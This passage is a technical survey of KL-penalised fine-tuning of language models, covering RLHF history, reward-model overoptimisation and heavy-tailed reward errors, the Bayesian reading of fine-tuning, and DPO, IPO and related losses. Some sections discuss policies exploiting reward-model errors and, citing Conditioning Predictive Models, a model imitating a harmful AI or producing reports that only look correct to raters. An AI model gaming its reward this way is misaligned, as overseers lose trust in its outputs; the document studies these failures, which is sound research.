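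A programming error showed that the penalty can keep a model's text fluent without keeping it acceptable. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so under the reversed reward the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

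With the correct signs, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labellers to prefer the tuned model to the original for 88 percent of the cheerful passages and 86 percent of the descriptive ones. The summarisation results were less convincing. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts, with β fixed at 0.03, to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. However, the model mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of each post. For news articles, with β fixed at 0.1, the model copied even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which changing β would not have corrected.

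### From summaries to instructions

In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to improve the quality of the comparisons by training labellers more carefully and monitoring their agreement with the researchers. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used it as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the fixed reference for the penalty. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones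 about 65 percent of the time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to many kinds of request and called their models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked outputs for the reward model. The researchers then trained the supervised model further with PPO, adding a penalty at each token for departing from the original supervised model. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the same GPT-3 model. These results made the method widely known, but they combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and do not isolate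 the contribution of the penalty.

In both projects, the difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. If those odds are 3 to 1, the Gibbs policy with β = 1 triples the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A small β therefore turns a moderate preference into a near certainty unless the reference strongly favours the other answer.

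Despite the penalty, InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's performance on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by adding a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to its original training text. The penalty averages over the fine-tuning prompts, so it does not directly discourage changes in how the model responds to other text, but the extra term does.

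### An anchor and a step limit

Training with PPO and a penalty limits relative entropy in two ways. The penalty grows with the policy's total departure from a fixed anchor, and PPO's clipping discourages large changes in a single update.

Neither clipping nor a trust region limits the total departure from the starting model. For a Gaussian policy, relative entropy grows with the square of the distance the mean moves, so ten equal updates in the same direction, each with a relative entropy of 0.01, produce a total relative entropy of 1. A penalty without clipping discourages a large total departure, but one noisy batch can still push the model a long way before later batches correct it.

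### The square root of relative entropy

Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π0) during training. They explained this with an approximation for small changes. If the policy changes only slightly, the expected reward rises in proportion to the change in the probabilities, while the relative entropy rises with its square. For the Gibbs policy, the approximation is

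gain in expected reward ≈ σ √( 2 KL )

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. In the three-answer example, σ is 0.572. At β = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.41, and the actual gain is 0.46.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training involved only small changes to the policy. They tentatively suggested that, as long as the line stays straight, training concentrates the model on behaviour it already has rather than teaching it new skills. But a straight line is weak evidence for this, because the formula is exact for the Gibbs policy at any distance from the reference if the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given relative entropy. This does not hold in general, since the actual gain in the three-answer example exceeds the prediction.

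### Over-optimisation and early stopping

The reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training policies with a range of penalty weights against an early version of their reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked more. As the policies moved further from the reference, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

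Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training policies against a separate proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d ( a − b log d ), with d = √KL

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at a relative entropy of 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting level at about 55.

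The researchers also varied the penalty. At any given relative entropy, a penalised policy had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than an unpenalised one, but the same gold reward. The penalty made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, so they set it to zero in their other experiments. These results fit the theory. The Gibbs policy earns the highest possible proxy reward for its relative entropy, because the proxy is the reward it optimises, but it need not earn the highest gold reward.

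The gibberish Ziegler reported is consistent with this result, because an unpenalised model can pass through good policies before it reaches bad ones. Someone still has to stop training in time, which requires a measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's step limit also slows the growth of the relative entropy, but they did not know why the limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Their findings come from one simulated setting, so they do not establish that a penalty never improves true quality.

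Two papers from 2024 add to the evidence that limiting relative entropy protects only partly against overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the reference gives a worthless answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1 percent adds about 10 points to the average reward but only 0.08 nats to the relative entropy.

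When a program can check the answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so the case for the penalty is different. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty when training models to write long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point.

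## Fine-tuning read as Bayesian updating, 2021–2026

By 2022, developers had a practical reason for using the relative-entropy penalty, because without it a model could end up writing gibberish that scored well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave a theoretical reason in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In their account, the pretrained model is a prior over texts, the reward is evidence about which texts people want, and fine-tuning approximates the posterior. They suggested that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for the task.

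### The argument from collapse

A policy maximises expected reward only by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or to several texts that tie for first place. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. A model that had tried every possible text would still concentrate its probability in this way, and even if one sentence really were the best, nobody wants a language model that can write nothing else. This argument is weaker for translation or summarisation, where a user may want only the best answer. Korbak and colleagues reply that a model with a full distribution over answers also provides a measure of its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

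They then derive the penalised objective from the optimality variable, using Jensen's inequality as Levine's tutorial does but with the pretrained model as the prior. With β set to 1, the overall probability of "yes" for a text drawn from the reference policy satisfies

log P(yes) = log Σ π(y) [ π0(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y) ] ≥ Σ π(y) [ r(y) − log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

The left-hand side is the log-evidence and the right-hand side is the penalised objective J. The two are equal when π is the Gibbs policy.

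The argument is most useful for separating modelling from inference. Developers first choose a target distribution (modelling) and then a way to approximate it (inference). A disappointing model may therefore have the wrong target or approximate the right one badly, and the two faults need different repairs. The exponential of the reward is only one way to define a target. To stop a model from swearing, for example, developers can give every text that contains a swear word a probability of zero and rescale the rest, which preserves their relative probabilities.

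### Targets for a whole collection of texts

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already built a method on this separation, called generative distributional control. A reward scores one text at a time, so it cannot directly express a requirement such as "half of all biographies should be about women". Their method takes a list of features φ and the average that each should have. For example, every text might have to be about sport, and half of the texts might have to mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet these requirements, the target is the one with the smallest relative entropy from the original model. When the requirements concern averages, it usually has the form

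p(y) = π0(y) exp( λ·φ(y) ) / Z

This is a Gibbs policy in which λ·φ takes the place of r/β. Suppose 20 percent of a model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50 percent. Then λ is log 4, or 1.386, so each biography of a woman becomes four times as likely relative to each of the others. Maximising a reward for writing about women would instead push the share to 100 percent. To find λ when there are several features, the program draws a large sample from the original model, weights each text by exp(λ·φ), and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the targets.

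The second stage trains a model to produce the target by forward KL:

1. Draw a text y from a sampling model q, which is at first the original model.
2. Raise log π(y) in proportion to π0(y) exp(λ·φ(y)) / q(y).
3. Whenever π has become closer to the target than q is, replace q with π.

The unknown Z affects only the step size. Replacing q matters when the required texts are rare. If only one in a thousand texts from the original model meets the requirement, an improved sampler produces many more useful examples from the same number of draws.

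In experiments with GPT-2, Khalifa and colleagues report that their method balanced meeting the requirements with staying close to the original model better than strong baselines did. They also found that replacing q made training converge faster. They present the experiments on averages as a possible remedy for social bias in pretrained models.

Forward fitting preserves variety only if the training samples represent the whole target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that, for mixtures of Gaussians, forward fitting to data from only some modes reduces the weight of the other modes to zero at the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* uses an approximation that needs less computation. It draws a group of answers from the current policy and trains the policy to match a Gibbs distribution over that group, so the group cannot include an answer that the current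 policy never produces.

### Testing the "double dissociation"

Korbak and colleagues argue that penalised fine-tuning works because it minimises divergence. Maximising reward without minimising divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimising divergence without maximising reward, as in Khalifa's generative distributional control, gives results comparable with penalised fine-tuning. They call this pair of results a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for evidence that two abilities can fail separately.

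The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. For a fixed reference and β, maximising the penalised reward and minimising KL(π || π*) are the same task, so no experiment on the penalised method can show that its results come from one rather than the other. Khalifa's method also favours some texts over others, because its target includes features and their weights. It differs from the penalised method in the direction of the KL divergence and in how developers specify the target.

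The gibberish that Ziegler's model produced when trained with an entropy bonus is more direct evidence against the conclusion. That training also minimised a divergence, but its target did not favour readable text. The successful methods all use a reference that already produces good text. The first half of the dissociation also has exceptions, such as Gao's unpenalised policies, which performed as well as penalised ones at the same relative entropy.

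*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that a more modest claim holds: penalised fine-tuning is a special case of distribution matching, which also includes methods, such as forward fitting, that do not maximise an expected reward.

### Sampling from the target without training

If the target is a posterior distribution, one can sample from it without changing the model's weights. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference and keeps each with a probability equal to its probability of "yes". In the three-answer example, this takes an average of 4.2 draws per answer kept at β = 1, and 10.3 at β = 0.5. For long texts the number of draws can be enormous, and a learned reward model may have no known maximum with which to scale the probabilities of "yes".

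Best-of-n sampling has a fixed cost of n draws. If there are no ties, it returns answer y with probability

n π0(y) F(y)^(n−1)

where F(y) is the probability that a draw from the reference scores lower than y. (With a very large number of possible answers, F is effectively continuous.) This is a Gibbs policy too, but with log F as the reward and 1/(n−1) as the penalty weight. Best-of-n therefore responds only to the ranking of answers. Doubling the reward of the best answer has no effect on it.

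The logarithm of F averages −1/n over the answers that best-of-n returns, so the relative entropy from the reference is

log n − (n−1)/n

This figure is an upper bound in general, because ties can only lower it. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. Reaching 10 nats, Ziegler's target for cheerful text, would take about 60,000 draws. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.240, 0.574 and 0.185. Its relative entropy is 0.464 and its expected reward is 0.95, while the Gibbs policy with the same relative entropy has an expected reward of 0.99.

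Both methods waste computation on answers that go wrong early. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts at once and drops the unpromising ones. After each token, it weights every partial text by ψ(new text)/ψ(old text) and resamples the collection in proportion to the weights. The twist function ψ estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a partial text. The exact average is the desirability z from Todorov's control problems.

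Suppose answer A begins with one token and answers B and C with another. At β = 1, the exact twist is 1 for A's first token and 3.50 for the first token of B and C. If seven of ten partial texts begin with A's token and three with the other, resampling raises the second group's expected share from 30 to 60 percent, the combined probability of B and C under the Gibbs policy. If the twist is inaccurate, the final weights still correct the distribution, but the method needs more partial texts.

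Zhao and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2024 and also used it to check other approximations. Each run gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, so its logarithm is too low on average. Including an exact sample from the target in the run reverses the bias. The resulting lower and upper bounds on log Z let developers estimate how far a fine-tuned model is from its target, which they cannot do from the reward alone. They can then tell whether a poor result comes from the target or from the approximation.

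### Whether a reward can be evidence

Some rewards supply a genuine likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the Gibbs policy is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and the likelihood is not arbitrary as long as the classifier estimating that probability is accurate.

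Rewards learned from comparisons are harder to interpret. Suppose labellers choose by Luce's rule and we learn that an answer beat a rival whose reward is 1. In the three-answer example, the probability of this win is 0.269 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.731 for C, so the posterior is 0.538, 0.357 and 0.104. The Gibbs policy at β = 1 is a larger update, to 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. It corresponds to learning that the answer beat a rival so good that it almost never loses, because the probability of winning is then nearly proportional to exp(r). Setting β to 0.1 corresponds to ten such wins. The exponential can therefore be read as evidence from comparisons, but no labeller has observed these wins.

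The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that any bounded utility over observations is the logarithm of some probability distribution, up to an added constant. Because this holds whatever the reward measures, the possibility of writing a reward as a log-probability does not count in favour of the Bayesian reading.

Defenders can reply that Bayesian updating does not need a true likelihood. In 2016, the statisticians Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed multiplying the prior by exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive weight, when the process that generated the data is unknown. They required that updating on two data sets in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. Since losses add, the factors must multiply, which leads to the exponential. The result is a generalised, or Gibbs, posterior. The Gibbs policy has the same form, with the negative reward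 as the loss and 1/β as w.

This answers the complaint about the missing likelihood but leaves β to be chosen by other means. A generalised posterior becomes more concentrated as data accumulate, because each new observation adds to the total loss. In fine-tuning, by contrast, more comparisons make the reward model more accurate without making its rewards larger, so the amount of evidence does not affect how far the policy moves. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

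### Training that stops before the optimum

The Bayesian identity describes a fully optimised policy, and real training usually stops earlier. This need not be a serious objection. Suppose training follows the natural gradient in very small steps, with a separate probability for every answer. After steps whose sizes add up to t, the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( s r(y) ), with s = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

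which is the Gibbs policy for a penalty weight of 1/s. With β = 0.1 and t = 5, that weight is 0.25. Without any penalty, s equals t and the weight is 0.2. In this idealised case, stopping early is a Bayesian update with weaker evidence, even when the objective contains no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, under idealised dynamics, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly when training maximises expected return.

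With a separate softmax score for each answer, the ordinary gradient changes each score in proportion to both the answer's current probability and its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers make up the rest. The first answer's score rises three times as fast, so its lead over the second grows, whereas the Gibbs policy would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. Language-model training adds shared weights, clipping and sampling noise. The posterior is therefore reasonably useful for predicting the direction of training, but not exactly where a given run stops.

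### When the reward model makes extreme errors

The learned reward determines the likelihood, so errors in the reward carry over to the posterior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward as far as it likes while keeping relative entropy close to zero. Suppose the error in the reward exceeds a large value t with probability 1/t³. Giving answers with errors above 100 a total probability of 1 percent raises the average reward by about 1.5, at a relative entropy of 0.08. Giving answers with errors above 10,000 a total probability of 1 in 10,000 raises it by the same amount, at a relative entropy of only 0.002. The policy's true utility hardly changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before. With a normally distributed reward of standard deviation 1, the largest possible gain at a relative entropy of 0.002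 is about 0.06.

In this case the posterior does not exist, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite, which leaves no finite Z to divide by. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum, but the problem remains in practice if the reward errors on a few texts are large enough.

The experiments in *Catastrophic Goodhart* found no clear sign of this in two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. So did one reward model's scores for random token strings, while the other's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found none worth exploiting, since a policy that used the best of them 1 percent of the time would have a relative entropy of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible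 strings, so it cannot rule out more exploitable ones.

Light-tailed errors in the reward model are not enough for safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Independence probably fails in practice. Suppose utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model's errors have standard deviation 2 for answers with utility between −1 and 1 but are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of utility. Yet the answers with the highest rewards are nearly all mediocre ones with large errors, and their average utility approaches 1 as one selects for higher rewards. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among mediocre answers, those with utility near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high reward.) Such dependence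 could explain why Gao's team saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

### Targets with a single likely answer

The argument from collapse suggests that the penalty preserves variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the target itself often has little variety to preserve. For any two answers, Z cancels and the Gibbs formula gives

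log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π0(y₁) / π0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

At β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers about 10^43 times as likely as the other. For the two probabilities to stay within a factor of ten, the rewards could differ by no more than 0.0023.

The same formula shows how much extra reward an answer needs to become as likely as one that the reference favours:

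| Reference favours the other answer by a factor of | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 38,000 | 0.011 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

The answer that is less likely under the prior becomes the preferred one only if its extra reward exceeds this amount. The last row is less extreme than it looks, because if each token of a 100-token answer is 10 percent less likely than the corresponding token of another, the whole answer is about 38,000 times less likely. In one of the simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a likely answer had reward 0.75 and an unlikely one had reward 1. The formula predicted that preference would switch to the unlikely answer at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

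When two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the reference, however weak the penalty β. The target therefore never makes an unusual correct solution more likely relative to a familiar one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model equally for writing 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The objective cannot fully explain this result, because its target keeps the original ratio between 1 and 2, and a run that settled on 2 moved away from that ratio. Sampling noise probably gave one answer a small lead, which ordinary gradients then enlarged.

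Their remedy changes the target. It picks the good answer z that the reference finds most likely and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β log( π0(z) / π0(y) )

This makes all good answers equally likely in the target. If B and C count as good in the three-answer example, the probabilities at β = 1 become 0.340, 0.330 and 0.330. With this change, many runs in the two-number test produced both numbers at nearly equal rates without losing accuracy. On creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 with standard methods to between 4.1 and 4.6, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

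The remedy cancels the effect of the prior among good answers, but the prior favours natural wording. The new target gives a bizarrely phrased correct solution the same probability as a clear one. Because there are far more bizarre solutions, a model that matched the target exactly would produce them most of the time. Training avoids this in practice partly because the model rarely samples them.

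*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to expected return and describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-answer example, A, B and C would then have probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 without a penalty. With this change, the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only sets how closely the policy follows the reference.

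### Fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor

Some alignment researchers took the Bayesian reading as a claim about what a fine-tuned model is. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how people could safely use a powerful language model if it is fundamentally a predictor of the world as seen through its training data. A prompt conditions the predictor on some text having appeared. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning with a relative-entropy penalty as another way to condition it, citing Korbak and Perez.

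On this view, safety depends on what the model infers from the evidence. If developers condition on an excellent research report, the model has to predict who would have written it. The author might be a careful scientist, but it might also be another AI system with harmful aims, in which case the model would predict what that system would write. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as one of the most serious dangers of the approach. They also stress that developers can condition only on observations, so a reward from human raters conditions on a report that looks correct to them, whether or not it is.

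Relative entropy roughly measures how unusual the evidence is. Conditioning on an event that has probability p under the reference produces a relative entropy of −log p, so 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The more heavily developers optimise, the more they rely on the model's predictions about situations to which it assigns very low probability.

Conditioning can also take place during pretraining. Korbak trained models on internet text together with scores for how well the text matched human preferences, so that a user could later ask for text with a good score. A model trained this way has seen real examples of the evidence users condition it on. Of the training objectives he compared, this one gave the best alignment and the most resistance to adversarial prompts.

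Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether prediction is the best framework for language models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They list other things training might produce, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own goals. The Bayesian identity cannot show which of these training produces, because it concerns only the probabilities of a model's answers. A conditioned predictor and a goal-directed agent could give the same answers to every training prompt and still behave differently on new ones.

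## Training losses derived from the Gibbs policy, 2023–2026

Ziegler and Ouyang fine-tuned language models by first fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training the language models against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The Gibbs policy is the ideal result of this process, but nobody can compute its normaliser Z for a language model. From 2023, researchers rearranged the policy's formula so that Z cancels or only scales the loss. They could then train the model towards the Gibbs policy on a fixed set of answers, much as in supervised learning.

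### Solving the formula for the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known of these losses, DPO. They start from the Gibbs formula solved for the reward, the same step that gave the shortfall identity, here with a prompt x:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Comparisons of two answers depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options, labellers prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

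P(y_w preferred) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x) ) )

DPO replaces π* with the model in training, π, and maximises the probability of the labellers' choices. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x) ) )

The three-answer example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the log-ratios log(π*/π0) of A, B and C are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441. The log-ratios of B and C differ by 1, as do their rewards, so C should win 73.1 percent of its comparisons with B. If it does, the average loss on these comparisons is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 1. Comparisons of A with B determine the gap between their log-ratios in the same way. Because probabilities must add up to one, these two gaps determine all three log-ratios. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, the policy that minimizes the loss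 is the Gibbs policy.

The quantity β log(π/π0) acts as an implicit reward. In the example, it equals the true reward minus log Z, which is 0.559. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer y_w and lowers that of the other answer y_l, with a weight of β times σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The σ factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

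### The original experiments and a later comparison

The first test of DPO, in 2023, used a task with a known reward. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive of two continuations of a film review, and DPO and PPO both learned from these choices. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every relative entropy from the reference, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The two methods have the same optimum, so DPO's advantage came from getting closer to it.

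They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of direct comparisons. For the same pairing, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47 percent of the time under one prompt and 54 percent under another, a larger difference than the four-point gap between the methods' results against human-written summaries. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

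In the dialogue test, DPO matched or exceeded best-of-128 sampling. The test had no useful PPO baseline, because the researchers found no setting at which a public PPO model did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they had used as the starting point for DPO.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percent. DPO's most durable advantage is therefore its simplicity, since it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

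### When labellers always agree

The loss has no minimum if one answer wins every comparison. Widening the gap between the log-ratios always lowers the loss further, so minimizing it pushes the losing answer's probability toward zero. The penalty weight β then has no effect on the target.

This can easily happen by chance. If C's true win rate against B is 73 percent and labellers compare them three times, there is a 39 percent chance that C wins all three. Many datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so every recorded preference looks certain. In practice, early stopping and sharing network parameters across prompts keep the gaps finite. A separate reward model also tends to give finite rewards, and the Gibbs policy for a finite reward still depends on β.

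Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO). As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out, they began with a more general objective:

average of Ψ( P(y preferred to y') ) − β KL(π || π0)

Here y comes from the model, y' is a rival from some other distribution, and Ψ is an increasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, so this is the usual penalised objective. The log-odds of a certain win are infinite, however. IPO instead uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, and its loss for one comparison is

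( β log( π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x) ) − ½ )²

The table shows the gap between the two log-ratios that minimises each loss for a single pair of answers.

| Share of comparisons won | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 5.0 |

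With IPO, β limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy even when labellers are unanimous. The survey reports that in Azar's synthetic experiment with a small set of actions, DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

IPO also does not use the Bradley–Terry model, but its target then depends on the answers used for comparison. If these are sampled from the reference policy in the three-answer example, A, B and C win 42, 65 and 82 percent of their comparisons. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.643, 0.288 and 0.069, much closer to the reference than the Gibbs policy for the original rewards. Stronger comparison answers would change the win rates and hence the policy, even if labellers' opinions of A, B and C stayed the same. A β that works for DPO is also not a sensible default for IPO.

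### Preferred answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. Suppose labellers compare only B and C, and prefer C. A network that lowers B's score by 3 may also lower C's by 2, because the two texts share most of their words. After rescaling, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.973, 0.017 and 0.009. The gap is exactly 1, so this policy has the same loss as the Gibbs policy. But C's probability has fallen from 0.05 to 0.009, and the probability that B and C lost has gone to A, which the labellers never compared.

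If each answer had its own score, a gradient step on this comparison would raise C's probability, so the decline comes from the weights the answers share. In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) observed such declines when fine-tuning language models on common datasets, especially when the two answers differed by only a few words. They add a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

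Another remedy adds a supervised term that rewards the model for giving high probability to the reference model's answers. This amounts to penalising KL(π0 || π), which is 0.52 for the distorted policy above and 0.21 for the Gibbs policy, so the combined loss is lower for the Gibbs policy. The supervised term also holds back changes that the comparisons support, because on its own it is optimised by leaving the reference model unchanged.

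*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the relative-entropy constraint as implicit in DPO's use of a reference model. The target policy does reflect this constraint, but the training loss does not include KL(π || π0) and has no term for answers that appear in no comparison. PPO with a KL penalty instead samples from the current model, so an answer that becomes too likely relative to the reference model soon appears in a batch and is penalized.

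### Answers that the data hardly cover

Even an exact solution to the penalised objective can go wrong when some of the estimated rewards are poor. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace this to a mismatch between relative entropy and statistical uncertainty. The comparisons come from the reference policy, so an answer that is rare under the reference has few of them, and its estimated reward may be far off. The researchers measure how well the data cover a policy π by its coverage coefficient:

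C(π) = average under π of π(y|x) / π0(y|x)

The number of comparisons needed to evaluate a policy to a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to its coverage coefficient, C(π). Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly. A policy that always gives an answer the reference produces once in a million draws has a relative entropy of only 13.8 but a coverage coefficient of a million.

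Their remedy is to penalise the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which equals half of C(π) − 1, as well as the relative entropy. For the best policy under this mixed penalty, φ(π/π0) takes the place of the logarithm in the formula for the reward, with

φ(z) = z + log z

The normalising constant still cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the new method, χ² preference optimisation, keeps the form of DPO. It replaces each log-ratio with φ of the ratio and clips the difference between the two resulting terms when it is very large.

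If rewards lie between 0 and R, the Gibbs policy can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + R/β. Suppose ordinary answers have a reward of 0, and the reward of a rare answer with a reference probability of 0.001 is mistakenly estimated as 2. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives the rare answer a probability of more than 0.99999, while the mixed penalty limits it to 0.018. If the estimate were correct, the mixed penalty would forgo most of the available reward at this β, and more data would justify a smaller β.

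Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. With n comparisons and β tuned for that policy, the shortfall is proportional to √(C/n). DPO needs the data to cover every policy the model could represent well. They also show that adding the supervised term to DPO does not give the same guarantee without a convexity condition, which language models do not meet.

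The proof relies on the strong assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), and the best β depends on quantities that the developer does not know. The researchers prove that no method can attain this kind of guarantee when no single reward explains the preferences.

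### Training on a model's own successes

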